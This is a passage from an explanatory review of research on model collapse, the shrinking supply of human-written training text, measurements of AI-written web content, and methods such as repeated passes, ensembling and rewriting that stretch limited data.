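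A model can avoid that trap and still be very inaccurate, though. Jangjoo and colleagues' formula for the long run implies that, with one real toss of a fair coin per round, the model's estimate is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100 percent heads. The model hasn't collapsed, but its estimate is practically useless. With 100 real tosses per round, and far more simulated ones, the estimate typically stays within about 3.5 percentage points of the truth.

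The result also gives variety only weak protection. If a model of thousands of equally common bird species gets one real sighting per round, then by the same formula, two random sightings from the model will show the same species about a third of the time. In the real data, this would almost never happen.

Jangjoo and colleagues found that a prior, a built-in preference for some estimates over others, can also prevent collapse, but whether it does depends on the model. For the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of random events, the prior they tried failed, while a small amount of outside data worked. They acknowledge that large neural networks have far more parameters relative to their data than the theory assumes.

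Some coverage overstated how practical the finding is. Live Science's *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves* reported that a single human-made data point could let developers bypass collapse, but also quoted Yasser Roudi, one of the paper's authors, saying that more work is needed. The researchers plan to test larger and more complex models.

### How much human data would guarantee stability

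Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, look for a ratio of human to synthetic data that keeps a chain of models close to the human distribution. In their set-up, each generation adds a batch of human data and a batch of synthetic data to the data from earlier generations.

Their main point concerns how to measure a model's closeness to human text. An earlier result used the ordinary geometric distance between lists of probabilities, which becomes misleading when there are many possible outcomes. Suppose one model uses half of a 50,000-word vocabulary, each word equally often, and another model uses the other half in the same way. The two models have no word in common, yet the geometric distance between them is below 0.01, compared with a maximum of 1.41. A guarantee that a model stays within 0.01 of human text would therefore not ensure that the two share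 any words.

The guarantee needs much more human data under a measure that treats these two models as completely different. To keep the error small, Marchi and colleagues suggest a ratio of human to synthetic data that grows faster than the number of outcomes raised to the power of 2.5. For 1,000 outcomes, that is over 30 million human examples for every synthetic one.

The theorem gives a ratio of human to simulated data that is sufficient for stability, but a far lower one may also work, so it isn't an estimate of what language models need. For a fair coin with perfect training and sampling at normal temperature, the sufficient ratio is slightly more than eight human tosses per simulated toss. But in the same equations, any constant share of human tosses eventually brings the model back to the right answer. The theorem does suggest that preserving rare outcomes takes more human data, since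 this ratio rises as the least likely outcome becomes rarer.

Experiments have not produced a general figure for the safe share of synthetic data in mixed training either. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes an upper limit on that share that depends on the task.

### Replayed random numbers

Some of the fastest collapses may be caused by the software that runs the models. Theory predicts that errors accumulate gradually, but some experiments with language models report repeated phrases within a few generations. Liu and Han (2026) found in *Break Step* that this software can explain the difference.

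To choose each token at random, a program needs random numbers, which a computer calculates from a starting value called a seed. The same seed always gives the same numbers, so researchers often fix it to let others repeat an experiment exactly. But if a researcher sends a batch of prompts with one seed to vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, every prompt gets the same sequence of random draws, so the draws at any given step favor the same words in every text.

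This does little harm once. But if the next generation uses the same seed, it favors the same words again, and training has already made them more probable. Liu and Han tested this with StableLM-2-1.6B, a model with 1.6 billion parameters. In each generation, the model continued 4,200 text openings, a filter kept 2,100 of the results, and they trained a fresh copy of the original model on those. They measured variety by the share of four-word sequences that were unique. With the same seed throughout, this share fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three generations. With a new seed for each generation, it fell only to 0.95.

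Seven models from five families showed the same pattern. They ended between 0.045 and 0.38 with a replayed seed, and at 0.98 or above with a separate seed for every prompt. Giving each prompt its own seed and reusing those seeds in every generation was also harmless in the two models tested this way. The fast loss occurred only when prompts shared a seed and that seed was repeated across generations.

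Correcting the faulty procedure does not undo all the damage, because the models have already learned the favoured phrases. Liu and Han switched the StableLM model back to separate seeds after three generations. The model recovered most of its variety, but 46 percent of its texts still opened with the phrase that had come to fill every sample.

They found signs of the same fault in one published study of model collapse, which used a model with 27 billion parameters. It is unknown how many other studies have the fault. It cannot explain the OPT-125M result, because beam search makes no random draws. Correct sampling also does not make repeated training safe. Even with separate seeds, five of eight models drifted slowly, and the other three became incoherent within three generations. The incoherent models' scores for unique phrases stayed high because nonsense rarely repeats itself, so this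 common measure of variety can miss a serious failure.

### From small models to leading ones

The largest models in these experiments are small by current standards. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) ran one of the more ambitious experiments in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*. They trained two models with 7 billion parameters on their own text for ten generations, using 50,000 passages per generation, and measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. Without filtering, this consistency rose for three generations, to 0.47, and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth, so an experiment that stopped after three generations would have shown an improvement.

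Discarding the worst 30 percent of the passages preserved the consistency, but discarding a random 30 percent did not. Guo and colleagues had a larger model pick the worst passages, for example by testing whether a reader could answer questions about them. The filter thus added knowledge that the model in training may not have had. Developers also add outside knowledge when they check synthetic data before use, but most of the classic experiments had no such step.

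Some theoretical work also describes repeated training without decline. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* reports that generations of simple networks that learn from one another's output can settle on a stable, well-structured set of data. The paper cautions that more realistic networks may behave differently.

A more basic difference is that most of these experiments train the same kind of model in every generation. Each model has the same size and starting abilities as the last, so it can improve on the text it receives only by chance. In practice, developers build larger models with better methods, and the synthetic text they use may improve too. In the regression formula from *Strong Model Collapse*, doubling the synthetic share of the data makes the floor on error four times as high, but the floor stays where it was if the synthetic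 answers are also half as far from the truth. None of these studies measured whether real progress is fast enough to offset a growing synthetic share.

Schaeffer and colleagues judge studies by how well they match actual practice, where compute, data and data quality are growing and old text remains available. They conclude that a catastrophic or unlimited rise in average error is unlikely. They do expect models to lose some rare data, but can't say how much or how quickly, and they think the relationship between data and performance may change. Their conclusions rest on a judgement about which assumptions are realistic, including that developers will continue to keep and find good human text. *Live Science* also reports that no deployed system has collapsed, but a model could lose rare knowledge without breaking down in a way users would notice.

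## Is the supply of new and varied human data shrinking?

Developers can keep old text, but they need people to keep writing to get new text. The stock of usable text, the rate of new writing and the variety of that writing can change separately. For example, people might write as much as ever while their writing becomes more alike or moves to places that developers can't reach.

### How much usable text exists

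The standard estimate comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), which starts with the size of Google's index, put at about 250 billion web pages (95 percent interval: 100 billion to 1.2 trillion). An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes, so the index contains roughly 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for uncertainty in every input gives a median of 510 trillion.

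Much of this text is not worth training on. Based on earlier filtering experiments, Villalobos and colleagues judged that 10 to 40 percent of web text is usable once duplicates are removed. Keeping a fifth of the 510 trillion tokens would leave about 100 trillion. Models can also learn from several passes over the same text, which makes it worth perhaps three to five times its actual size. The widely quoted "effective stock" of around 300 trillion tokens includes this repetition, so the amount of distinct usable text is much smaller.

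The largest training sets in 2024 had about 10 trillion tokens, and their size had been growing 2.4-fold a year. Four more years at that rate would bring them to about 330 trillion. A second projection started from compute. At six operations per parameter per token and 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of *C* operations uses

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{20}{6}\,C}$$

tokens. Combining the two projections gave 2028 as the median year in which a single training run would use the entire stock, with a likely range of 2026 to 2032. That run would take about $5 \times 10^{28}$ operations.

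Because demand was growing so fast, even large errors in the estimated stock would not change the date much. At 2.4-fold growth a year, a stock ten times as large would last only 2.6 years longer. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that closed social media platforms and private messages held about two quadrillion tokens of text, and calculated that adding it to the stock would delay the date by about a year and a half. They doubted that developers could use most of this text, because that would seriously violate users' privacy.

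Fortune (2024) reports that an earlier version of the forecast, from 2022, predicted that high-quality text would run out in 2026, but researchers have since learned to make better use of repeated text. The 2024 paper concluded that developers would probably get around the shortage with synthetic data, other kinds of data and methods that learn more from each example, so it did not predict that progress would stop.

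### Training sets since the forecast

Published figures roughly followed the projection for the first year. According to Epoch AI's table, Meta's Llama 3 used 15 trillion tokens in April 2024 and Alibaba's Qwen3 used 36 trillion in April 2025, 2.4 times as many. If that rate continued, data sets would reach 300 trillion tokens in the second half of 2027. Epoch AI estimates that language data sets in general grow 3.7-fold a year, and at that rate they would reach 300 trillion around the end of 2026.

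But most of the models it lists from the following months used less text than Qwen3. Moonshot's Kimi K2 used 16 trillion tokens and Zhipu's GLM 4.5 used 23 trillion. The exception is OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, at 150 trillion. That is over six times the figure for the smaller model OpenAI released on the same day, so the apparent jump may mostly reflect how hard it is to estimate undisclosed data. The table ends in August 2025, and several leading developers don't publish the size of their training sets.

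Token counts also overstate how much human text has been used when they include synthetic text, as Nemotron-CC's 6.3 trillion tokens do. A training set could therefore pass 300 trillion tokens while plenty of human text remained unused. Epoch AI later reported that each potential bottleneck to further scaling could probably be overcome.

### How fast new text arrives

People write a great deal, but little of it adds to the public web. Villalobos and colleagues expect the indexed web to grow by at most 10 percent a year, or about 50 trillion tokens, although they estimate that people uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens in 2024, counting social media posts and messages. Much of the rest is private. Old pages also keep disappearing, and estimates of the share of links that stop working each year range from 2 to 16 percent.

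These figures assume that the average internet user keeps writing the same amount in the same kinds of places. The assumption would fail if people asked a chatbot the questions they used to post on public forums, because neither the questions nor the answers would then appear on the public web.

Meanwhile, OpenAI's models reportedly produced 100 billion words a day in 2024. Over a year that is about 46 trillion tokens, nearly as much text as the whole indexed web would gain at the fastest growth rate Villalobos and colleagues expected. The 46 trillion figure doesn't measure how much of the output ends up on public pages.

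### How much of the new text AI writes

Four studies have tried to measure it with AI detectors, programs that estimate from patterns of wording whether a model wrote a text. Two come from the marketing industry: Law (2025), in *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content (Study of 900k Pages)*, which the search-marketing company Ahrefs published, and Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*. The others are Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, and, for the Pew Research Center, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*

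| Study | Sample (English text) | Detector | Result | Reported errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 900,000 new pages from April 2025, one per domain | Ahrefs' own | 2.5% wholly AI, 71.7% mixed, 25.8% wholly human | None given |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Websites first archived between August 2022 and May 2025 | Pangram v3 | About 35% AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025 | None on test texts of over 50 words |
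| Graphite | 55,400 articles published between January 2020 and March 2026 | Average of Pangram, Copyleaks and GPTZero | About 50% mainly AI since early 2025 | Flagged 1.4–1.8% of articles from before ChatGPT; missed 0.1–2.0% of AI articles |
| Bestvater and colleagues | 10,000 pages from each of 49 web crawls, January 2021 to July 2026 | Open Pangram | 10% of all pages in July 2026 show signs of AI; 35% of those dated after ChatGPT's release | Flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT |

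The results differ partly because the studies count different things. Bestvater and colleagues sampled whatever was online, including many pages older than ChatGPT, so their 10 percent figure covers old and new pages together. Their 35 percent figure covers only new pages that carry a publication date. Only 10 to 15 percent of all pages carry one, so the figure is based on at most 1,500 pages, and the Pew Research Center warns that dated pages are not a random selection. The figure matches the one from Dolezal and colleagues, but both studies used detectors from the same company, so they could share the same errors.

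Graphite looked only at articles, a format marketers favour, and found a higher share than the 35 percent in those two studies. The share of new articles written mainly by models rose from 36 percent a year after ChatGPT's release to just under 50 percent in early 2025, and has stayed close to that since. In 2022 the European police agency Europol estimated that AI would generate 90 percent of online content by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).

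Graphite suspects that publishers lost interest in AI-written articles because those articles do badly in search results. Detectors might also be missing more AI articles than before. Graphite checked the error rates on articles from three recent models, but not on AI drafts that a person had rewritten. Even if the AI share of new articles has levelled off, the share across the whole web can still rise steadily, as Bestvater and colleagues found, as long as new pages contain more AI text than old ones.

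In the first half of 2026, 9.4 percent of .com pages showed signs of AI text, compared with 4.6 percent of .org pages and about 1 percent of .edu and .gov pages. The true figure for .edu and .gov pages may be lower, because the detector flagged 0.2 to 0.6 percent of them even before ChatGPT existed.

We can't tell from these shares whether people are writing less. Suppose people used to publish 100 articles a day. If they still do, and models add another 100, the AI share is 50 percent and nothing has been lost, though developers have to sort through twice as much text. If models have instead replaced half of the human articles, the share is also 50 percent, but the supply of new human writing has halved. To tell these cases apart, someone would have to count the human articles, but all four studies report only proportions.

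### What a "mixed" page contains

Law found that 74 percent of new pages contain some AI text, and nearly all of those pages mix it with human writing. This is the most alarming number in the table, but it comes from a detector, which classifies pages by their wording and not by where the information came from. If a beekeeper writes down how a disease spread through her hives and has a model tidy up the prose, a detector may call the page mixed or even mostly AI, even though its information is new to the web. A page that a person writes by paraphrasing three other websites counts as fully human but may add no new information.

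People seem to edit AI-generated text often. In a survey of marketers for Ahrefs' *AI in Content Marketing* (2025), 87 percent used AI to help create content, but only 4 percent published purely AI-generated text, and 80 percent manually checked AI content for accuracy. Such checks can remove errors but don't necessarily add anything new.

The size of the mixed category also depends heavily on the detector. In Graphite's sample, GPTZero classified 6.4 percent of articles as mixed, and Pangram found AI-assisted text in 1.9 percent. Ahrefs' detector classified 71.7 percent of pages as mixed, including pages where it attributed only a small part of the text to AI. The samples also differ, but hardly enough to explain the gap. Law's study gives no error rate for the detector, which Ahrefs was about to launch as a product. The 71.7 percent figure is therefore weak evidence of how much human writing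 AI has displaced.

The model can still replace the beekeeper's regional terms with standard ones, which keeps the facts but loses some rare language. It can also leave out an odd detail that doesn't fit the usual description of the disease, and details like that make the page valuable.

### Blocked crawlers and paid access

Human text can also become unavailable while people go on writing it. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, describe a rapid decline in the body of web data open to AI developers. Publishers increasingly use software or new terms of use to keep crawlers (programs that download web pages automatically) from collecting text for training, according to *The AI revolution is running out of data. What can researchers do?* (2025)

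Blocking a crawler stops future downloads but doesn't erase copies a developer already has, so it mainly affects new text. It may also change the mix of text. If newspapers block crawlers and sites full of low-quality marketing copy do not, the text that remains freely available gets worse, even though the newspapers publish as much as before. Restricted access may also skew measurements of AI text. The Pew Research Center notes that its sample probably underrepresents pages behind paywalls or logins, so the share of AI text on the web as a whole may differ from the share in the sample.

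Companies that can pay can still get some of the blocked text. Fortune reported that by mid-2024, OpenAI and Google were signing deals for Reddit posts and for text from news organisations. Academics and smaller developers are therefore likely to lose more data to the restrictions than the companies that train the largest models.

### Whether new text is less varied

Dolezal and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on variety. They used a program to convert each website's main text into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, then measured how similar those numbers were for random pairs of sites. On this scale, identical texts score 1 and unrelated texts score close to 0. Pairs of AI-generated or AI-assisted sites averaged 0.0701, which is 33 percent higher than the average of 0.0526 for pairs of other sites. The sampled sites also tended to be more alike overall in months with more AI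 text (a correlation of 0.47).

The effect on the web as a whole is much smaller than 33 percent. If 35 percent of new sites involve AI, only about 12 percent of random pairs consist of two such sites. Assuming that a mixed pair is no more alike than two human sites, average similarity would rise from 0.0526 to about 0.0547, or 4 percent. Average similarity is also a poor measure of whether the most unusual pages are being lost. It could barely change while a small number of them disappeared, or it could rise because models added many similar pages, even if no human writing was lost.

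The comparison also doesn't prove that AI made the writing more alike. People may use AI mostly for subjects that many sites already cover, such as product advice, and those sites would resemble one another whoever wrote them. Randomly choosing which writers could use AI would avoid this problem. Dolezal and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, which reports that AI suggestions push people's writing towards Western styles and diminish cultural nuances. That would make even the text people write themselves less varied.

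The web-wide evidence on style is less clear. Dolezal and colleagues measured how many three-character sequences texts share and found no significant link between that overlap and the amount of AI text (a correlation of 0.24). But with only 33 monthly samples, a correlation must reach about 0.34 to be significant, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect. In their survey, 83 percent of American adults believed that AI was making online writing more uniform.

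Bestvater and colleagues did find that particular writing habits are spreading. Compared with 2023, web pages in 2026 use about twice as many em dashes, 63 percent more commas before the "and" in a list, and more than twice as many words typical of AI, such as "delve" and "testament". These habits could spread without much changing a page's overall mix of letters, so the two results don't conflict. The spread of words like "delve" matters little for what a model can learn. A loss of unusual subjects and experiences would matter far more, but neither study measured how much of that material has gone.

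### New human data that isn't on the web

Developers are also paying for data that would otherwise not exist. *A Stargate for Data*, an opinion piece by willdepue, estimates that outside data suppliers have roughly $7 billion in yearly revenue and predicts more than a tenfold increase by 2030. The estimate excludes what AI companies spend on collecting data themselves.

This money cannot buy as much text as the web supplies. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. At that price, $7 billion would buy at most 2.5 trillion words, less than a tenth of the text used to train Qwen3, and it would buy even fewer from experts, who charge more than typists. Commissioned data is therefore worth buying only for its content. The web contains mostly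 what people felt like publishing, but a developer can commission the specific cases it lacks, such as a specialist's reasoning about a rare illness.

According to the same piece, the leading models have seemed so similar because their developers trained them on largely the same internet, and private collections will make them diverge. If so, the data available to any one developer could become less varied even as the data held by all developers together became more varied. Outside researchers would struggle to check this because the collections are secret.

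Conversations with users are another source of new text. They cover problems that people have, including many that nobody would write a web page about. Villalobos and colleagues mention these conversations as possible training data. They also suggest that models could learn from sensors or real experiments, and they think this will become necessary if AI is to know more about the world than people do. The amount of such data could be huge. One forecast they cite put the yearly production of genetic data at 2 to 40 million terabytes by 2025. But DNA sequences teach a language model little about contract law, and Villalobos and colleagues consider it uncertain how often data from one field would help in another. They estimate that all the images and video on the web are equivalent to about 1,650 trillion tokens of text, which they judge too little to prevent a shortage.

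People who are paid to write text can have a chatbot write it instead. *Pew Research warns AI-generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026) reports growing concern about a similar problem in surveys, where AI writes some of the answers, though the Pew researchers argue that rigorous polls remain reliable. Such answers are a bigger risk for developers who pay for expert work than for pollsters, because a model's guess about a rare case can look competent to anyone who isn't an expert.

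## How far can existing text be repeated or rewritten in place of new text?

If new text runs short, developers can train on the old text again or have a model rewrite it. Either way, they get more training text but few new facts.

### Repeated passes

Training adjusts a model's parameters only slightly for each token, so one pass over a text leaves much of it unlearned. But a second pass teaches the model less than the first, because it already predicts the general patterns better and more and more of what remains is specific to that text. After enough passes the model overfits, meaning it memorises details that help it predict its training text but make it worse at predicting other text.

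Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured how quickly the benefit fades by training over 400 models. One model with 8.7 billion parameters made four passes over 44 billion tokens. Its error was only 0.5 percent higher than that of a model of the same size that saw 178 billion different tokens once. To describe such results, they convert repeated text into an equivalent amount of fresh text:

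$$D_{\text{eff}} = U\left[1 + r^{*}\left(1-e^{-r/r^{*}}\right)\right]$$

*U* is the number of distinct tokens, *r* is the number of passes after the first, and *r*\* is a constant of about 15. By this formula, four passes are worth 3.7 times the distinct text, 16 passes are worth 10.5 times, and no number of passes is worth more than 16 times.

The formula cannot describe overfitting, because the performance it predicts never gets worse with more passes. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) instead counts repeated tokens as fresh ones and adds a penalty for repetition. In its simplest form, the penalty is proportional to the number of extra passes times the number of parameters per distinct token, so it is largest for large models trained on little text. In the best-fitting form, each extra pass does more harm than the one before.

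They also tested which formula gives a better choice of model size and number of passes over the data. With 500 million distinct tokens and $2 \times 10^{19}$ operations, the older formula gives 950 million parameters and seven passes, and that model reached a perplexity of 19.3. The new formula gives 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, and that model reached a better perplexity of 17.7.

No single number of passes is safe in every case. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) trained models of different sizes on the same billion tokens. A model with 127 million parameters did best after about 15 passes, and one with 2 billion did best after about four. When they gave larger models proportionally more distinct text, the best number of passes over web pages stayed near four.

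In most of Chai and Xiong's runs, a token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. But at up to 20 training tokens per parameter, repeated text was worth only half as much as fresh text on average by the fourth or fifth pass. Its value fell much faster than Muennighoff and colleagues' formula gives, perhaps partly because Chai and Xiong did nothing to discourage overfitting.

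The harm from repetition also depends on the kind of text. Chai and Xiong trained a small model separately on seven sources, for up to 16 passes each. By the end, error on program code had risen well above its lowest point, while error on books had not risen. The late passes did more harm on sources with less varied vocabulary. Repetition may therefore be a poorer substitute for new text when the text is uniform.

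Repetition can work better in post-training. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 paper on teaching models from long worked solutions, finds that several passes over a small dataset can beat one pass over a larger one at equal compute.

### The error that more compute cannot remove

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how well a model could do with unlimited compute but a fixed amount of text, in this case 200 million tokens from the web. With ordinary settings, too many passes over the text or too many parameters made the results worse. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even with the best number of passes chosen for each.

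The remedy was much stronger weight decay, which pulls every parameter towards zero throughout training. A parameter stays large only if the text keeps pushing it away from zero, so isolated details are harder to memorise. The largest models needed over 30 times the usual strength. Lovelace and colleagues likewise found that strong weight decay cut their overfitting penalty by about 70 percent. In principle, it could also suppress rare facts.

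With weight decay properly tuned, larger models did better again. Kim and colleagues fitted the formula

$$\text{error} = 3.43 + \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}}$$

where *N* is the number of parameters in billions. If the number of passes stays the same, ten times as many parameters take ten times as much compute:

| Parameters | Relative compute | Predicted error |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 1 | 3.776 |
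| 1.5 billion | 10 | 3.463 |
| 15 billion | 100 | 3.433 |
| 150 billion | 1,000 | 3.430 |

The first tenfold increase in compute lowers the error by 0.313, the second by 0.030 and the third by 0.003. The estimated floor is 3.43, however much compute is added. The largest model trained had 1.4 billion parameters, so the last two rows are extrapolations. But repeating the runs with different random starts changed the estimated floor by at most 0.02.

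### Averaging several models

The floor of 3.43 applies to a single model. An ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are averaged, can do better with the same text. Kim and colleagues trained several models that differed only in their random starting values and the order of their training text.

Each model's predictions depend partly on the training text and partly on chance in its training. Averaging several models' predictions cancels some of the error due to chance. If these errors are independent across models, averaging two models halves this part of the mean squared error, and averaging five cuts it by 80 percent. Kim and colleagues also cite a theory that a single model tends to learn only one of several useful clues. For example, one model might predict "Paris" after a mention of France and another after a mention of the Seine, and their average can use both clues. Averaging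 doesn't correct errors that all the models share, including those caused by information missing from the text.

Kim and colleagues estimate that the floor for an ensemble would be 3.17 if both the number of models and their size were unlimited. A loss of 3.17 rather than 3.43 means the correct token gets about 30 percent more probability. The standard method, which also repeats the text as often as that helps, would need 5.17 times as much text to do as well. This estimate extrapolates both the number of models and their size. The best ensemble they trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, did as well as the standard method would with 3.75 times as much text.

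More text would still help far more than weight decay and ensembles. The best error with ordinary settings was 3.75, and Kim and colleagues' fits suggest that it would fall to about 1.9 with unlimited text. The two methods together close roughly a third of that gap.

An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to run as one, but distilling it into a single model keeps most of the benefit. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models write new text, then trained a single model of that size on a mixture of the new and original text. That model's error was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best ordinary model of the same size. Even a model distilled from just one other model of the same size outperformed the model it was distilled from.

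Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) explain in *q0* that a teacher can help even when it has seen only the same text as the student, because its probabilities carry more information than the text itself. After "My sister's name is", the text gives one name, while the teacher indicates how plausible many different names are. Repeated training on model output can cause collapse, but in this method the original text stays in use throughout.

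Mandal and colleagues build a larger ensemble with less training by saving a copy of the model every two passes through the text. Each new copy learns partly from the predictions of the last, so quality improves from one copy to the next. Using 100 million tokens and a model with 1.8 billion parameters, they matched a conventional ensemble of eight models with less than a quarter of the training. Their longest experiment, which made 960 passes in total, did as well as a simple public training recipe would with about 12.9 times as much text. The conventional ensemble already reached a multiple of about ten against that recipe, so the 12.9 isn't comparable with the 5.17 of Kim and colleagues.

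In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) worked out how to divide a compute budget between bigger models, more passes over the data and more models in an ensemble. When they reproduced Lovelace and colleagues' method on 100 million tokens, the error fell to 3.35 at about $10^{19}$ operations and then rose. With ensembles and settings adjusted to each model's size, the error was 3.27 at that budget and below 3.20 with ten times as much compute.

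### Rewriting web pages

Developers can also have a model rewrite existing web pages, for example in the style of an encyclopedia or as questions and answers. A rambling forum post about a dripping tap might become "Why does a tap drip? Usually because the washer has worn out." *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewritten and augmented web text now commonly contributes tens of billions to trillions of pretraining tokens.

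Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters to compare rewritten text with ordinary web pages. At the larger data budgets, models reached the same error 5 to 10 times faster when one third of their text was rewritten than when all of it came from web pages. Models trained only on rewritten text learned no faster than those trained on web pages. The best share of rewritten text settled at around 30 percent.

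Kang and colleagues also trained models on textbook chapters that a model wrote from scratch on topics taken from web pages. Models trained only on these chapters did notably worse than those trained on web pages. Models trained on one third textbooks and two thirds web pages overtook those trained only on web pages after about 20 billion tokens, but models trained on two thirds textbooks did not. Synthetic text seems safer to train on when it stays close to a human-written page.

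The fivefold to tenfold gain is a reduction in the training needed. It doesn't mean developers could manage with a fifth or a tenth of the human text, because the rewritten pages themselves came from the web. The comparison was with unfiltered web pages, so part of the gain probably came from removing clutter, which a good filter could also have done.

In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) compared rewritten text with a stronger baseline, a carefully filtered web collection called DCLM. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, half of them rewritten, and averaged the scores on 12 benchmarks. DCLM scored 13.8. The rewritten pages came from a different high-quality collection, which scored 11.8 before rewriting. Pages rewritten as maths problems scored 15.3, tables 14.8, question lists 14.5 and tutorials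 14.3. Simply paraphrasing the pages in the style of Wikipedia scored 13.1, which beat the originals but not DCLM.

In this study, the best share of rewritten text was 60 to 80 percent, at least double Kang and colleagues' figure. The difference may arise because Kang and colleagues tested how well models predict many kinds of human writing, while this study used benchmarks, which consist largely of questions and so resemble the rewritten pages. Niklaus and colleagues caution that part of the benefit may come from this similarity in format. Rewriting pages as tables raised the score on one reading test by almost 19 points but lowered the score on a test of everyday situations from 9.3 to 7.7.

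Rewritten text can also be too uniform. When Niklaus and colleagues asked the model Qwen 3 for 10,000 maths problems, 7,619 began with the same heading. Another model, SmolLM2, followed instructions less reliably, and only 68 percent of its outputs in a smaller sample contained complete solutions. Its text still made better training data, which Niklaus and colleagues attribute to its greater variety. Adding original web text made up for some of what the rewritten text lacked. Tutorials alone scored 12.3, and tutorials mixed with web text scored two points more.

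Rewriting could help progress compound if better models wrote better training text, but these experiments give little sign that they do beyond a modest level of ability. Niklaus and colleagues found no consistent benefit from using models with more than about 1 billion parameters to rewrite text, except with one complicated instruction. Kang and colleagues found that a model with 8 billion parameters produced better text than one with 3 billion, but one with 70 billion was no better than the 8-billion model and sometimes worse. Both studies judged the text by training fairly small models on it, so larger models might still benefit from text written by a more capable model.

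Rewriting is more promising for pages that a filter would discard. Niklaus and colleagues replaced half of a high-quality collection with rewritten low-quality pages, and the score rose from 11.8 to 13.0. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a German language model, reports that models trained only on rewritten low-rated pages did about as well as models trained on pages that were better to begin with. Villalobos and colleagues counted only 10 to 40 percent of web text as usable, so rewriting discarded pages could enlarge the stock considerably.

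However, rewriting loses some of the original. The German pages shrank from 84 billion tokens to 73 billion, and the paper suggests that repetitive, colloquial and non-educational material disappeared. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), the average document shrank from 1,243 tokens to 708 when a model rewrote it as an encyclopedia article. The lost material may be what made a page unusual.

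### What reuse cannot add

The bird learner described earlier has a photo archive that covers only 1,000 species. Looking through the archive repeatedly, averaging several learners or redrawing the photographs may help it recognise those species, but not any others. A model that rewrites text can add facts from its own training, which may be new to the model trained on the rewritten text. But somebody had to record those facts first, and the rewriting model also adds its own mistakes. Generating answers that an outside check can confirm is a different method, and it isn't limited to what people have already recorded.

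Reuse can still help with rare facts that are already in the text. Kandpal and colleagues found that models answer a question better when more documents cover the relevant fact, and repeating or rewriting a page gives the model more chances to learn it. Rewriting also varies how a text presents a fact, which Behnia and colleagues found helped small models recall facts in unfamiliar contexts. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes a method that alternates between training and rewriting, and rewards new versions that stay faithful to the source and cover what the model has not yet learned. Most of these studies report average errors and benchmark scores, which make it hard to tell whether such methods improve knowledge of rare facts.

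### The gains in years of data growth

Each measured gain can be expressed as the number of years the supply of text, or the demand for it, would take to grow by the same factor. Kim and colleagues put web text's growth at 3 percent a year, and Villalobos and colleagues put it at no more than 10 percent. Training sets had been growing 2.4-fold a year before 2024.

| Method | Worth in text | Years of web growth at 3% | Years at 10% | Years of growth in training sets |
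|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four passes, by Muennighoff and colleagues' formula | 3.7 times | 44 | 14 | 1.5 |
| Kim and colleagues' best tested ensemble | 3.75 times | 45 | 14 | 1.5 |
| Kim and colleagues' estimated limit | 5.17 times | 56 | 17 | 1.9 |
| Mandal and colleagues' longest experiment | 12.9 times | 87 | 27 | 2.9 |

The gains in these rows can't be added together because each row uses a different baseline. They match decades of growth in the web but only one to three years of growth in developers' demand for text. The forecast that a single training run would use all the text by 2028 already allowed for repeated passes. If Kim and colleagues' limit also held for the largest models, that date would move to about 2030.

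It is uncertain whether the saving would hold at much larger scales. Kim and colleagues' fits suggest that it stays roughly constant as the amount of text grows, but they tested at most 1.6 billion tokens, and the estimated stock of distinct usable text is some 60,000 times larger.

Compute is a further obstacle. By Baron and colleagues' rule of thumb, training a second model is worthwhile only above roughly $1.4 \times 10^{4} \times U^{1.9}$ operations, where *U* is the number of distinct tokens. For 100 trillion tokens, that is about $6 \times 10^{30}$ operations, around 100 times the compute of the run expected to exhaust the stock. This estimate is rough, because the rule comes from experiments with at most 400 million tokens, but it suggests that ensembles would become worthwhile for general web text only long after a shortage had begun.

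They could be useful much sooner in fields with little text. Kim and colleagues further trained an existing model with 3 billion parameters on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6 percent on three maths tests, compared with 39.2 percent for one model trained in the usual way on 73 billion tokens. Only part of the improvement came from using an ensemble. The average score of a single model trained on the 4 billion tokens rose from 30.6 to 34.5 percent when its parameters were adjusted after smaller batches of text, and to 35.8 percent with repeated passes.

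## Can a model learn new things from checked practice instead of human examples?

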